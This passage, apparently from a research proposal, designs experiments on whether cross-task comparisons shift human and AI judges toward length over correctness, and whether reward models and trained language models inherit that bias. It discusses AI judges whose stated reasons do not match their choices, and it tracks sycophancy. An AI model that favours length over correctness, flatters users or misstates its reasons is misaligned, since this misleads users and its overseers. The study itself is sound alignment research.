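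In the last column, judges like length no more than before, but correctness influences them less, perhaps because they can't tell whether the recipe would work. Their choices alone can't show whether they care less about correctness or have more trouble seeing it, but giving a group of judges a list of the errors would help to separate the two. Either way, a reward model would learn a higher relative weight on length.

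A single κ for each level may be too simple. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, noise depends on the pair, and choices are easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect. Under that model, a pair that differs only in length is as easy as a pair that differs only in correctness, whatever the weights are. Ratios the team estimated from such pairs would then be wrong.

The team could check its ratios by finding the point at which judges are indifferent between two answers. Suppose a minor error lowers an answer's value by 0.8. At the start, judges would be evenly split between a short correct answer and one with a minor error that was 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 doublings longer, or about 3.0 times as long. If λ rose from 0.5 to 1.05, the flawed answer would need to be only 1.7 times as long. Noise that pulls choices towards 50–50 can't move this point, even if the amount of noise varies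 from pair to pair.

### How many choices the experiment needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a 50 per cent rise in λ/α between same-prompt and cross-task comparisons, even if κ halves. It would estimate the ratio at each level from pairs that differ only in length and pairs that differ only in correctness. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of choices it needs of each kind at each level is approximately

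n = 7.85 × V / (ln 1.5)²

V is the sum of 1 / (p(1 − p)z²) over the four groups of choices, where p is the share of judges who choose the longer or correct answer and z is its log-odds. If the long answers are four times as long as the short ones, the figures are:

| Group of choices | p | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, differing in length | 73% | 5.1 |
| Same prompt, differing in correctness | 83% | 2.8 |
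| Different tasks, differing in length | 68% | 8.2 |
| Different tasks, differing in correctness | 69% | 7.3 |

V is 23.3, so n is about 1,100. If the long answers were only twice as long, n would be about 2,700, because a weaker effect on choices is harder to measure. Detecting a doubling of the ratio would take about 330 choices of each kind with the larger length difference and 720 with the smaller one.

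The full experiment has three features and four levels, so it needs 12 × 1,100 = 13,200 choices. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, and each text appears many times, so the team might double this to 26,400, or 60 for each of 440 people. Another 20 choices per person would cover the indifference test and repeated pairs. At two minutes a choice and $18 an hour, paying the judges would cost about $21,000. Large prompt offsets would raise the number of choices needed, so the team should run a pilot to find prompts whose answers people like about equally.

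With this many choices, a finding of no change would also be informative. If the estimated ratio did not change, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a fall of about 25 per cent to a rise of about 33 per cent, so the team could rule out a rise of 50 per cent.

### From abstract criteria to shallow proxies

To test whether unlike texts lead people to use more abstract criteria, the team would ask judges to explain some of their choices. An assistant would remove any words that revealed the task, and coders would then rate the explanations for abstractness, as Johnson's coders did. Having to give reasons can change what people choose, so judges should explain only about one in six of their choices, and should find out which ones only after choosing. Higher abstractness ratings for cross-task choices would support this step in the hypothesis, while similar ratings at all four levels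 would count against it, at least for judges of text.

A rise in both abstractness and λ/α would not show that one caused the other. To test for a causal link, the team could have some judges do Xu and colleagues' category-naming task, to make them think abstractly, before they compare answers to the same prompt.

If λ/α or φ/α rose for these judges, abstract thinking would be one reason judges rely on shallow proxies. If the ratios rose only when the tasks differed, the direct influence of shared features would be a better explanation. The ratios could also fall, as the study of chocolate advertisements suggests.

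Another group would make cross-task comparisons but would be given a criterion, "Which answer does more of what its user asked for?" If their ratios stayed close to those from same-prompt comparisons, developers could avoid the problem by changing the question. These extra groups could be smaller than the main group because each would need comparisons at only one or two levels.

### Checking that choices express preferences

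Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose four checks on a judge's consistency that would fit this experiment:

| Check | What the team would do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | Repeat a pair in a later session | The judge has no settled view |
| Wording | Reword the prompts or question without changing the meaning | The judge forms a view from surface cues |
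| Order | Swap the positions of the two answers | The judge isn't comparing carefully |
| Across items | Use several pairs that test the same standard | The judge has no coherent standard |

For choices between two answers, the first three checks measure the share of repeated pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer. Guessing would produce 50 per cent. The check across items uses the correlation between a judge's responses to related pairs.

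Ghafouri and colleagues applied such checks to two public datasets of ratings. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real attitude and that 14 reflected views formed on the spot. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

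In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7 per cent of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Repeated pairs would also let the team measure noise without fitting the choice model. If errors are independent, a judge who picks the correct answer 83 per cent of the time should make the same choice twice in 72 per cent of repeated pairs. If κ halves, the judge is right 69 per cent of the time and repeats the choice in 57 per cent of pairs. Inconsistency therefore rises by 15 percentage points, the same increase Shubatt and Yang found between their easiest and hardest problems, so halving κ is a plausible assumption.

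But these checks can't detect a stable bias. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can easily pass a repeat test. A judge who always chose the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent, both over time and when the order of the answers was swapped. Asking judges how they understood the question could reveal such biases, and so could looking at their choices on pairs in which the shorter answer is correct.

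Removing inconsistent judges could also distort the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. It is unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model. If cross-task comparisons make judges inconsistent, removing those judges would hide the effect. The team should therefore select judges only by their consistency on repeated same-prompt comparisons, and report the results with and without the judges it excludes.

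A few pairs with an obvious winner would catch judges who aren't paying attention. Jin and colleagues included one such question in their travel survey, and 198 of 230 people answered it correctly.

### Letting judges pass over hard pairs

Judges who have to answer every question may guess when they can't compare two texts. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced distinguishability queries to reduce this problem. A judge sees two pairs, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and gives a preference only for that pair. The answer also gives information about the strength of preferences. This assumes that the easier pair has the larger difference in value. According to the paper's summary, the method learned faster than earlier ones on tasks in which robots move or handle objects.

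A pair of texts may be easier to compare because its answers differ more in quality or because they are more alike in kind. The team could separate these causes by controlling which pairs appear together. If both pairs are cross-task and one has a larger difference in correctness, the judge's choice between them indicates how visible that difference is. If only one pair shares a prompt, and the differences in correctness, length and fluency are the same in both pairs, the choice measures comparability. If judges chose each kind of pair about half the time in this second case, that would cast doubt on the idea that unlike texts are harder to compare.

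Letting judges pass over hard pairs could make a length bias worse, since Kivetz and Simonson's participants relied more on the shared attribute in choices they found easy. The team should therefore ask judges to answer a random sample of the pairs they passed over, and compare λ/α in that sample with λ/α in the pairs they didn't pass over. If the ratio is higher in the pairs they didn't pass over, distinguishability queries would reduce noise but increase bias.

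### Adding AI judges

AI models should judge the same pairs, which would be cheap. Bansal and colleagues paid about $100 for roughly 50,000 comparisons by ChatGPT.

The team should use models from several companies, because a million choices by one model would give a precise estimate of that model's weights but little evidence about other AI judges. The team should also show every pair in both orders and keep both results, since recording a reversal as a tie loses information about noise.

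Strong models may detect every serious error, and a judge that is always right gives the team no usable estimate of α. The AI version would therefore need subtler errors, including some that a model can find only by working through a calculation or running a program. The team would also need to test whether the AI judges' explanations matched their behaviour. If a model's stated reason for choosing an answer is that the answer is accurate, but adding an error to it doesn't change the choice, the explanation isn't evidence of the criterion the model used.

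If the ratios shifted for people but not for AI judges, developers could use AI judges for cross-task comparisons. They would still need to check that the AI judges' same-prompt weights were acceptable, because a judge can have a strong length bias that is the same in both kinds of comparison.

### Training matched reward models

A criterion shift in the choices matters for AI training only if a reward model learns it. The team would train four reward models from the same starting model, with the same prompts, answers and number of labels, and repeat each run several times:

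| Source of the labels | What the comparison with cross-task labels would show |
|---|---|
| People comparing answers to the same prompt | The total effect of changing the kind of comparison |
| People comparing answers across tasks | – |
| People comparing across tasks with a supplied criterion | Whether better instructions reduce the effect |
| A simulated judge comparing across tasks | The effect of the shift in criteria alone |

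The simulated judge would use weights estimated from people's same-prompt comparisons, but κ and prompt offsets estimated from their cross-task comparisons. It would label the same cross-task pairs as the human judges. Its labels would therefore have a similar amount of noise and the same variety of tasks, but no change in criteria. If the models trained on human and simulated cross-task labels treated length the same way, people's criteria would not have changed in a way that affected training.

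About 10,000 labels per model would be within the range Sun and colleagues used. The answers should be edited versions with known correctness, so that the simulated judge can score them, but they should come from different prompts than the test prompts. The tasks should keep their usual lengths during training, so that recipes, for example, are generally longer than summaries. If every task had the same mixture of lengths, the prompt offsets would have no length preference to absorb, and the experiment would exaggerate the danger.

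### Testing what the reward models learned

The simplest test is to have the reward model score edited answers to a single new prompt, so that offsets cancel. The team would then calculate the reward model's own λ/α by dividing the points it adds for doubling an answer's length by the points it deducts for a serious error.

Suppose the judges' ratio rises from 0.31 to 0.66 in cross-task comparisons. If the reward model trained on human labels learns the whole shift as a general rule, its ratio on one prompt should be about 0.66, compared with 0.31 for the model trained on simulated labels. If offsets absorb the whole shift, both models should have ratios of about 0.31, but the model trained on human labels should give higher average scores to prompts that usually have long answers. A ratio between 0.31 and 0.66 would mean that offsets absorb part of the shift, which the earlier calculation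 with mixed weights predicts when judges respond to the actual length of each text.

Full absorption would be evidence against the claim that the language model acquires the bias, though a developer who selected answers from a mixed pool would still have a problem. If the judges' choices clearly shifted but neither the ratio nor the offsets changed, the reward model would have failed to learn the shift, and the team should check whether there were enough labels.

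The team should also reword the test prompts. Zhou and Li measure how often a reward model ranks four answers in the same order under three wordings of a request. A high score isn't enough by itself, because a reward model that ignored the prompt and ranked answers by length would be perfectly consistent.

The other main test is to have each reward model pick the best of n answers from the same language model, with n rising from 1 to 100. This exposes small biases, because a larger pool contains more extreme answers. If length and score follow a joint normal distribution, the chosen answer is longer than average by

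correlation × standard deviation of length × E(n)

where E(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 50 words, the extra length is:

| Correlation between score and length | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 words | 18 words | 25 words |
| 0.3 | 15 words | 26 words | 38 words |

The gap between the two reward models grows from 5 to 13 words. The team would also record how many of the chosen answers contain errors. If the longer choices also contain more errors, that would be much stronger evidence of harm than greater length alone, which might only reflect a link between length and quality.

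Accuracy on pairs can't replace this test. Zhou and Li tried several ways of using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a reward model. One ranked 61.3 per cent of pairs correctly and another 58.2 per cent, but they chose the best of four answers almost equally often, 37.2 and 36.8 per cent of the time. Their benchmark uses at most four answers, so it doesn't show what happens at larger n.

Finally, the team would use each reward model to train at least two language models and have them answer new prompts. If the models trained with human cross-task labels wrote longer or more polished answers with more errors than those trained with simulated labels, the bias would have passed from the judges to the language models. If the reward models differed but the language models' answers did not, the bias would not have passed from the reward models to the language models under those training conditions. The team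 would also track confidence and sycophancy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.
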